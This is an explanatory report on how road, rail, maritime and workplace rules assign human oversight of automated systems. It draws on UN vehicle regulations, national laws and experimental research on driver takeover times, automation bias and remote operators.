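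When the system asks the driver to take over depends on the cause. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, it must ask early enough for the vehicle to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck, it asks when it detects the event, and for a failure it asks immediately. The driver gets a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and any film or game on the car's own screen must stop. Within 4 seconds, the warning escalates and must include something the driver can feel, unless the vehicle is stationary.

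The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless the traffic requires it. If the driver has not taken over, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than 10 seconds after the takeover request started. The manufacturer may allow longer. If the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

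Taking hold of the wheel ends a takeover request only if the driver is also attentive, so grabbing it in surprise is not enough. The system judges attentiveness by whether the driver is looking at the road or mirrors or has turned their head towards the driving task. The driver can also switch the system off deliberately or override it through the steering or pedals. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, and the design must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system disengages.

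If the driver does not respond, the vehicle switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It must head for the least risky place to stop under the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder. If it can't change lanes, it stops in its own lane. It may not move off again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

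At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres during a 10-second takeover request, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. If the car holds its speed until it brakes, a request tied to a motorway exit would have to start at least 520 metres before the exit. A driver who falls asleep just after the last availability check could still count as available for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warnings and 10 seconds of the takeover request. The car would travel about two kilometres before it began its stopping manoeuvre. The system would be driving the whole time, but the person the law relies on as a fallback would be asleep.

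The introduction to the regulation states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules allow exceptions. The system may weaken or suppress the driver's input if that input would create an imminent risk of collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. The system performs such a manoeuvre, without needing consent, when braking below 5 m/s² could not avoid a collision. This is close to the division that Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis supports, in which the machine makes the final decision when a person has too little time to respond.

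### The UN regulation for vehicles without a fallback driver

A separate UN regulation covers automated driving systems more generally, including those with no person ready to take over. The UN's vehicle-standards forum, WP.29, adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the package the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

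After the vote, the text is still a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, according to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. WP.29 also adopted a parallel global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law. This option suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

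The new regulation works differently from No. 157. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that it relies more on a company's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. This approach gives the company more freedom to choose its method but leaves outsiders fewer numbers to check.

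The regulation distinguishes features that need a fallback user, a person who must take over on request (ADSF-1), from those that do not (ADSF-2). According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before handing over. If the user does not respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the regulation's version of the minimal risk condition.

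The drafting may be less settled than that summary suggests. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises change requests from September 2026 by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. One would require an ADSF-1 feature to fall back to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a handover, or when it could not complete one. Another would require the system to end the handover and stop the vehicle if the user is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out. A third would let the system increase its control again if the vehicle responds unsafely while the user is taking over. The governments seem to agree on the intended default but not to think the text secures it in every case.

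Where the vehicle stops is also partly unsettled. Guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a vehicle at a complete stop with the parking brake on, and allows for different ways of reaching that state. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objects to an earlier draft of the guidance, which implied that a vehicle without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. SAE's replacement text requires features with and without a fallback user to aim for a safe, lawful stopping place after leaving their operating conditions. The drafters have postponed until the next phase of work the question of what to conclude when a vehicle stops as designed and its chosen position then contributes to a collision.

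### What the UN text leaves open about remote staff

The new regulation is weakest in its treatment of remote staff. It uses the word "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Remote termination disables an automated driving feature until someone lifts the order. A remote person can use it to prevent the system from acting, but not to advise a vehicle that has already stopped and needs help.

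GlobalAutoRegs' proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would fill part of the gap. It uses "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" interchangeably for cases where the system needs support with a tactical choice but continues to perform the whole driving task. This matches what SAE International calls remote assistance. An earlier draft recorded only that the drafting group could not agree on definitions.

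A British paper of October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, distinguishes between remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. It proposes settling these definitions before adding any duties. One possible later duty would set how the system must perform when expected remote support does not arrive. For a car waiting in a queue of requests during a blackout, that rule would matter most. The working group's deadline for draft amendments is January 2029.

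When a police officer gives a vehicle an instruction, any of several people could be responsible for responding. Under guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, a vehicle must have a strategy for detecting and responding to an officer who orders it to pull over or avoid a road. An ADSF-1 feature may hand control to its fallback user. A manufacturer may also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the vehicle. Each option needs different training and controls, and remote staff also need a working connection to the vehicle.

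### Germany, France and the United Kingdom

Germany gave remote staff a legal role before the UN did. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas and creates the role of technical supervisor, a person who can switch such a vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It can then propose a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor approves or refuses the manoeuvre, and the vehicle performs it only with approval.

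This is a human decision point in the strict sense, because the proposed manoeuvre cannot begin until a person has answered. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre instead, the vehicle must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger people. Either the supervisor or the vehicle can therefore block a manoeuvre, which leaves the vehicle stationary.

The German law sets no deadline in seconds. The supervisor must assess a proposal when the vehicle signals it, and must promptly contact the passengers once the vehicle is in a minimal risk condition, but does not have to watch each vehicle continuously. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have technical qualifications as well as a driving licence. Neither the law nor the ordinance sets how many vehicles one person may supervise, so the company and the authority that approves its operation must deal with the queues that form when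 several vehicles need a decision at once.

France places more emphasis on the driving licence. Only an authorised person who holds one for the relevant class of vehicle may intervene remotely, according to a guide by the transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM (2024). A decree of August 2022 separates the operator, who intervenes, from the supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures. The German supervisor, by contrast, oversees vehicles.

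Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, if a journey needs someone aboard who can take control, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the automated feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, and the company that obtained the vehicle's authorisation is responsible for how it drives. When the vehicle issues a takeover request, a transition period begins, with a length set through the authorisation. The immunity ends when this period does, whether or not the user has taken over, but the vehicle must still be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond.

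For a journey without a user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator, who is responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way. The operator cannot serve as a hidden safety driver, because under the Act a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A vehicle that was safe only because staff watched its cameras, ready to brake, would fail this test.

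Much of the Act still needs detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, still describes the listing of vehicles under an earlier Act, from 2018.

### California and the federal government

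California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The state's earlier rules called a person a "remote operator" whether they only monitored a vehicle or also drove it. The new rules separate remote drivers from remote assistants, much as SAE International does, and set qualification and training requirements for each. A remote driver needs the same licence as a driver in the cab.

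The rules also open the permit system to heavy trucks. California had excluded automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, which kept driverless freight off its roads. A company must still test with a driver aboard, and then without one, before it can move to commercial use.

The package requires companies to answer calls from police and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. This deadline does not apply to requests from the vehicles' software, so a company could meet it on every call and still take several minutes to advise its own vehicles.

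The department can now also restrict the number of vehicles in a company's fleet, or where and under what conditions they run, without suspending the company's permit. Through this slower form of human decision, an official can rule out a whole class of actions until the company has fixed a problem, but cannot stop a particular lane change.

No federal safety standard sets the qualifications, staffing or response times of remote assistants, although the emergency-braking standard does assign one urgent action to the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has begun to revise its voluntary guidance, which companies can decline to follow. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 and listed "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" among the possible chapters. The comment period is due to close a year later.

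U.S. Senator Edward Markey, who later questioned companies about their remote staff, introduced the Stay in Your Lane Act with Senator Richard Blumenthal in 2025. The bill would require manufacturers to define the conditions in which their vehicles can operate safely and to keep the vehicles within those conditions. It would limit where the system may act, but it does not address how quickly a remote assistant must reply.

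### The road rules side by side

| Rule | Who may start an action | Who must answer | Time allowed | Without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 (in force) | The driver activates the system, which then acts alone | The driver | At least 10 seconds, except after a severe failure | The vehicle stops, in its own lane if necessary |
| UN Regulation No. 185, ADSF-1 (not yet in force) | The system, while the feature is active | The fallback user | The "time available for transition" | The vehicle goes to a mitigated risk condition; governments have asked for clearer wording |
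| UN Regulation No. 185, ADSF-2 (not yet in force) | The system | No fallback user; remote staff may advise | No agreed rule for remote staff | The system must reach its own safe stop; duties when remote help fails are under discussion |
| Germany, driverless vehicles (in force) | The vehicle, but a supervisor must release a proposed manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule | The technical supervisor | No fixed number of seconds | The vehicle stays stopped |
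| UK Act, with a user-in-charge (partly implemented) | The system, once engaged | The user-in-charge | Set through each authorisation | The vehicle must cope safely; the user loses immunity |
| UK Act, without one (partly implemented) | The system | The licensed operator | Not fixed in the Act | The vehicle must be safe without immediate intervention |
| California, driverless vehicles (adopted April 2026) | The system, or a remote driver | The company's remote staff | 30 seconds for calls from emergency officials | The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition |

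Only two rules in the table give a time in seconds. Only one of them, the 10-second minimum in UN Regulation No. 157, concerns a request from the vehicle, and it applies to a person sitting inside. Legislators had some reason not to set a figure for remote staff, because a driverless vehicle has to be able to stop unaided, so a late reply from a remote assistant should cause delay rather than a collision. That reasoning works less well if the vehicle stops on a level crossing or at a junction that fire engines need than if it stops on a quiet street.

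### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it in a safe state.

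Article 14 mostly describes a person on the loop and does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The oversight requirements in Article 14 do not apply directly to vehicles, because the Act places vehicles among the products with their own approval laws. These laws include the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the general safety regulation for motor vehicles. The European Commission must take the oversight requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the vehicle legislation. Railway and marine equipment get similar treatment.

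The binding European rules on a vehicle's fallback therefore come from vehicle law, which the European Union divides by whether a driver is expected to take over. Fully automated vehicles have their own EU regulation, and the rules on monitoring a driver's availability do not apply to them. For systems that hand control back to a driver, the EU relies on UN Regulation No. 157.

Article 14 does cover some transport software, including safety components used in managing road traffic. A program that controls traffic signals could therefore need human oversight under the AI Act, while a driverless van would not. These duties do not apply yet. The EU's 2026 "omnibus" amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses such as traffic management, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

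### Trains and ships

Railways settled their role names earlier, using grades of automation that describe what staff still do. At grade 1, a driver drives the train, and an automatic system protects against errors such as passing a stop signal. At grade 2, the system drives between stations, while a driver in the cab usually starts the train and deals with disruption. At grade 3, there is an attendant on board but no driver at the front. At grade 4, the train needs no staff on board.

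At grade 2, it is unusually clear who may start the train, because a person gives the command to depart and the machine does the rest. Stopping is also a safer default for trains than for cars, because signalling keeps other trains out of the occupied stretch of track, while nothing equivalent protects a car that stops in a motorway lane. Even the highest grade still depends on staff elsewhere, though, because someone may have to get passengers out of a train stranded in a tunnel.

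The International Maritime Organization (IMO) used four degrees of ship autonomy when it reviewed its treaties. The first is a crewed ship with some automated functions, the second is a remotely controlled ship with a crew on board, the third is a remotely controlled ship without a crew, and the fourth is a ship whose own system makes the decisions. The IMO's timetable for its code on autonomous ships called for a voluntary version in 2026 and a mandatory version in force from 2032.

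Under these maritime rules, a human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation but need not be aboard. This assigns responsibility for the voyage more clearly than most road rules do, though it doesn't establish whether the master approved a particular turn. Ships also have no general equivalent of stopping at the roadside, since a vessel without power drifts, and one that stops in a shipping lane may be in the path of others.

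### Warehouses and dispatch offices

No general rule requires a planner to approve a stock order. An employer may let software reorder bottled water without approval, require a person to sign off on every pallet, or require review only above a spending limit. Employers have the same freedom over most routes and loading plans. The law is stricter when the software's decision affects a worker or when a machine could injure one.

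Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers software that dismisses a courier, but normally not software that picks the courier's next street. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to drivers whose accounts the ride-hailing company Uber had deactivated. Uber argued that its staff were involved, but the court found that the company had not shown their role to be more than symbolic. Courts rarely examine, as this one did, whether the person who approved a decision exercised any judgement.

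The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform, including many delivery couriers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The AI Act will add oversight duties for software that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance.

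The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as warehouse robots, to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and stop or restart the machine remotely. The person is on the loop, supervising the robot without having to approve each trip between the shelves.

US federal rules require commercial truck drivers to stop when bad weather or other conditions become dangerous enough, and they forbid carriers to coerce drivers into breaking safety rules. Dispatch software may not take the decision to stop away from the driver. If the road is too icy, the driver must refuse to continue, even if a routing program calculates that the delivery is still on schedule.

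### An assigned duty and the ability to perform it

Investigators can use a legal text to establish who had a duty, such as whether a driver was supposed to be watching the road or whether a company needed a licensed operator. The text is poor evidence that the person could perform that duty. For example, the 10-second minimum for driver takeover in UN Regulation No. 157 does not show that a driver absorbed in a film can understand a roadworks layout in that time.

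The gap is probably widest for Level 2 assisted driving, where the driver must supervise throughout. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the safety group ETSC argues that drivers become less attentive as these systems become more capable, though the drivers remain fully responsible in law. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls long monitoring followed by a split-second intervention "a recipe for disaster". The main safeguard in the rules is that the driver must stay "visually engaged", which a camera can check by tracking the driver's gaze.

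ETSC campaigns for stricter rules, and its statement is an argument rather than a measurement. But if its objection is right, approval tests would have to establish whether a driver who is looking at the road has noticed a stationary lorry ahead and would brake in time. A camera can confirm only that the driver is looking at the road, so researchers have to test how drivers respond when they approach a stationary lorry.

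## Laboratory and test-track experiments on people who supervise automation

Researchers stage the same hazard for many drivers and time their responses. Most use simulators, where nobody can get hurt. The usual measure is takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many experimenters count an input as deliberate only if the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%, so resting a hand on the wheel isn't enough.

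### Takeover with 5 or 7 seconds of warning

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a simulator that moved like a real car. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they did a visual search task on a screen. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and would alert them if it needed help. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the car issued a takeover request. Half the drivers got the request 5 seconds before they would reach the crash (about 170 metres away), and half got it 7 seconds before (about 230 metres away). A smaller group drove the same road manually, with no warning tone.

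Drivers given 5 seconds began braking after 2.06 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds after 3.10. The 7-second group therefore used about half of the extra time before acting and had the other half for the manoeuvre. The quicker responses were generally worse. Three drivers in the 5-second group came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was always empty in the simulator, but on a real road, drivers who didn't look could have hit a car in their blind spot.

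The distracted drivers also handled the car more roughly than the manual drivers. With 5 seconds of warning, their peak acceleration averaged 6.81 m/s², compared with 2.89 m/s² for manual drivers in the same situation. With 7 seconds, the averages were 5.67 and 1.78 m/s². The difference between the 5-second and 7-second groups could be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that distraction harms a takeover than that 7 seconds of warning is safer than 5. The comparison with manual driving is also limited because it included only 13 manual drivers.

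### Takeover without a deadline

Many takeovers are routine, such as those before a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control in a simulator when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers reading a newspaper were slower, and their response times varied more.

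At that speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver may not have needed that long, because nobody had set a deadline, and a person who can finish a paragraph first may well do so. But a designer who allows 10 seconds because drivers take about 3 in emergencies is still assuming that every driver will recognise how urgent the request is.

### What lengthens a takeover

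*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects how long people choose to wait more than how fast they can act.

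The most useful results come from comparisons within a single study, where the experimenters changed one condition and kept the others the same.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the system reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| The driver is holding a device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| The driver's eyes were closed* | 1.19 seconds longer |
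| The driver has a visual task but free hands | 0.29 seconds longer |
| The driver has already done one takeover in the experiment | 1.00 second shorter |
| The request includes a sound, instead of being only visual* | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| The driver can anticipate the request* | 0.54 seconds shorter |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, but conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82. An average therefore hides the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) made this point in a lecture on the results, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and added that the analysis measured how fast people took over, but not how well.

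*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and concludes that no fixed warning time suits every driver and situation. In one experiment it describes, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84, so a driver two standard deviations slower would need about 8 seconds. In another, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic.

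More warning usually helps. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, found that earlier requests to take over led to safer responses. But Liang and colleagues argue that beyond some point more warning makes responses worse, partly because a driver who sees no reason for a very early request may treat it as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. That seems sensible, but the prediction would have to be accurate for slow, unusual drivers, about whom the experiments provide the least evidence.

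### Why the hands return before understanding

Touching the wheel is a short, practised movement, and the wheel is always in the same place. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed with the situation, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding traffic takes longer because the driver has to look in several directions and see how things move. A driver can see in one glance at the mirror that there is a car behind, but may need another glance to see that it is gaining.

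Researchers call this understanding "situation awareness". De Winter and colleagues describe it as perceiving the relevant things, grasping what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. For example, a driver might notice that a parked car's front wheels are turned outwards, realise that the car may pull out, and get ready to brake. Drivers also need to know what their own car is doing. If they wrongly think it's still steering, they may not correct its path in a bend.

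Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured the gap between readiness and awareness. In a fixed simulator, 60 people aged 20 to 76 drove on a motorway under four conditions: driving manually, monitoring the automation, reading on a tablet or playing Tetris. After the most distracting drives, 90% of drivers had reached each of these stages within the times shown:

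- first look at the road: 3 to 4 seconds
- hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals: 6 to 7 seconds
- automation switched off: 7 to 8 seconds
- first looks at a wing mirror and the speedometer: 12 to 15 seconds

A driver could therefore be in full control of the car for several seconds before checking what was behind it. Mirror and speedometer glances came up to 5 seconds later than those of manual drivers in the same situation, and even drivers who had been monitoring the road reacted late. Glances are a better sign of understanding than a hand on the wheel, but they are an imperfect measure, because a driver can look in a mirror without taking anything in, or understand the danger ahead without needing the mirror.

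On-road studies suggest a similar delay. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) cites one in which drivers' visual attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to its level in normal manual driving. In the paper's own experiment, eight Dutch driving assessors, who train examiners, sat in a car that seemed to drive itself in real traffic jams but was controlled by a hidden driver. Thinking aloud, the assessors said they needed to check their surroundings immediately and to know why the system had handed over. They also kept monitoring the traffic, although the instructions allowed them not to. Eight experts on a first ride can't show how commuters would behave after a year, but their comments suggest that a request that gives its reason, such as "roadworks ahead", would be a simple improvement because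 it leaves the driver less to work out.

Drivers may also steer less well for a while after taking over from automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers but drove less steadily after taking over. A possible reason is that manual drivers constantly use what they see to guide their hands, and automation interrupts this link even when drivers keep watching the road.

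### Drivers who watched and still crashed

In most of these studies, drivers were allowed to look away from the road. Drivers using Level 2 assistance must watch it throughout, and the safety case often depends on their doing so. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, using three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of the experiments, involving 76 drivers, the car took no action to avoid an obstacle.

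*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives the details for those 76 drivers. Each driver supervised a Volvo from behind the wheel for 30 minutes on a track near Gothenburg as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat helped simulate a highly reliable system. All the drivers had learned beforehand that they had to supervise and that the system might not respond to objects in the lane. For 60 of them, this included classroom training. If they looked away too long or too often, the car displayed a reminder.

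Then the car in front changed lanes, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 3 seconds and 60 metres away. The drivers could also have seen the object briefly from the top of a rise about 8 seconds earlier. The Volvo didn't brake or warn them. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded, and the crash rate was similar with and without the requirement. Some drivers never put their hands on the wheel. Those who crashed differed from the others in what they expected of the car. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed. The drivers who crashed had seen the object, but 95% of them said they had expected the car to act.

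The trust ratings call for some caution because the drivers gave them after the event, and those who had just hit the inflatable car may have found it easiest to say they had expected their own car to brake. Having staff in the back seat may also have made the test seem safer than a real road. Attention was still relevant, because 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the previous half-hour, although these drivers were looking ahead when they needed to respond.

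To prevent this kind of collision, a driver has to see the object, realise that the car will not avoid it, and act in time. Gaze monitoring checks only the first of these. A more reliable system gives the driver more reason to expect it to act, so improving the automation can make it harder for the driver to realise that the car will not avoid the object.

Even so, 55 of the 76 drivers prevented a collision that would have happened every time without them. A company can reasonably count a watching driver as a safeguard that fails fairly often in a sudden, unannounced conflict. Given the sample size, the true failure rate in this test could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%, and it would differ on a real road. Assuming a rate near zero because the driver is looking ahead would be a serious mistake. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either avoid relying on the driver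 or make it unmistakable that the car needs someone actively driving.

A driver may also be unable to do what the manual requires. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator test of 32 people using Level 2 assistance. When the system reached its steering limit in a bend, all of them crossed into the oncoming lane, and moving their hands back to the wheel had added to their reaction time. In another scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although half of the participants had received an explanation like those in real manuals.

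*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds that drivers can lose awareness unintentionally because their minds wander during monotonous tasks. If the automation fails suddenly, they may not have time to regain it. A reminder to look at the road can redirect a driver's gaze more easily than their attention.

### Following advice and missing what the software misses

A planner or dispatcher who uses software usually has more time than a driver, but can make the same mistake of assuming that nothing is wrong because the system hasn't raised an alert. Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out, as when a dispatcher overlooks a warming refrigerated trailer because no alarm has gone off. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information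 that contradicts it, as when a dispatcher sends a tall lorry under a low bridge because the route planner chose that road, even though the map shows the height limit.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students on a simple flight simulation in which they tracked a target and watched several gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

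This experiment is valuable because it includes a comparison with unaided students. The events were easy to notice, and the unaided students, who knew that nobody else was looking, noticed nearly all of them. The figures are a poor estimate for professional dispatchers because they come from students with little at stake.

Later experiments by the same group tested some remedies. Pairs of people made both kinds of error as often as individuals did, which weakens the case for adding a second approver. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Telling students that they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance also reduced the bias. This gives some support to naming a responsible person.

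How much a failure harms performance also depends on which step the software has taken over. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As automation increased, people performed better while it worked, but they knew less about the situation and performed worse when it failed. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

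Depot software might forecast when bottled water will run out, or it might recommend that the planner order forty pallets. A planner given a wrong forecast still has to think about how much to order and may notice something odd, whereas a planner given a wrong recommendation can approve it without thinking about demand at all. Recommendations may still be worth using, because the gain in normal operation may outweigh the occasional loss. But a company can't assume from gains on ordinary days that the planner is still as able to catch errors.

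### When a person and a machine do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Decision tasks tended to show losses, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, tended to show gains.

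A conscientious person can make the results worse than the software's alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose software makes 1,000 routing decisions and gets 50 wrong, while a dispatcher alone would get 150 wrong. When they work together, the dispatcher corrects 20 of the software's 50 errors but replaces 38 of its 950 good routes with bad ones, leaving 68 errors. The dispatcher can point to 20 real corrections and would have made far more errors alone, but the software would have made only 50 without help.

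Counting errors equally can be misleading, though. If the 20 corrected routes would have sent lorries under low bridges and the 38 new mistakes each caused a ten-minute delay, the dispatcher was well worth having. Most of the experiments measured average performance on tasks such as sorting images or judging text, so they provide little evidence about rare, severe harm. They also used systems from before mid-2023. AI has improved since, so adding a person may now lower average performance on more tasks.

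Very few of the experiments assigned some cases to the software and others to the person in advance. The meta-analysis is therefore much stronger evidence against having a person review everything the software does than against sending that person a few well-chosen cases.

### Approval and veto compared

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared approval and veto in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people each supervised one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft searching for targets. They controlled the aircraft manually, approved the computer's proposals before it acted, or let it act unless they objected. The computer's advice was always right for half of the participants and right 95% of the time for the others. On some measures, participants performed clearly better with approval than with manual control or a veto. The effects of approval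 on workload, awareness and trust varied with the number of aircraft and the quality of the advice.

A sample of twelve people is too small to be conclusive, and requiring approval suits aircraft that can circle while they wait better than it suits a car in traffic. However, the finding fits what is known about omission errors, because a bad proposal that a busy supervisor overlooks goes ahead under a veto rule but not when approval is required. Requiring approval also gives the supervisor a reason to look at each proposal.

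Requiring a person's consent doesn't guarantee a useful check. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked airline pilots to fly simulated descents with automation that could not proceed without their consent. Some air traffic control instructions, or the automation's way of carrying them out, conflicted with other goals of the flight. Although the pilots were experts in their field, they often failed to notice these conflicts and gave their consent.

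### Remote operators: video, delay and several vehicles

A remote operator has to understand the scene from video, without having felt the car brake or heard the traffic. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed ten people eight driving videos and stopped each one partway. The participants then described what was happening and what might happen next, moving back and forth between describing and predicting. The study helps designers decide what to ask when they test operators. It had no group that watched the same scenes from inside a car, so it can't show how much understanding is lost over video.

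In *Teleoperation* (2019), Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues had 28 people drive remotely in a simulator with different network delays. A delay of about 300 milliseconds made their driving worse, although a varying delay was not consistently harmful. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the driver is steering from a slightly outdated position. In experiments with remote-controlled manipulators in the 1960s, William Ferrell found that people coped with long delays by making a small movement and waiting to see its effect before making another, a method that does not work for a car in moving traffic.

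The same delay hardly affects remote assistance for a stationary van, because the van does its own steering. The person's thinking time causes a longer delay. If a remote assistant studies the picture for 20 seconds before permitting the van to pass a parked lorry, a cyclist may have arrived by then. The permission is safe only if the van checks the road again before it moves.

Supervising more vehicles eventually makes decisions worse as well as slower. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, the operators performed significantly worse on three measures and knew less about the situation. Performance appeared to decline once an operator was busy more than about 70% of the time.

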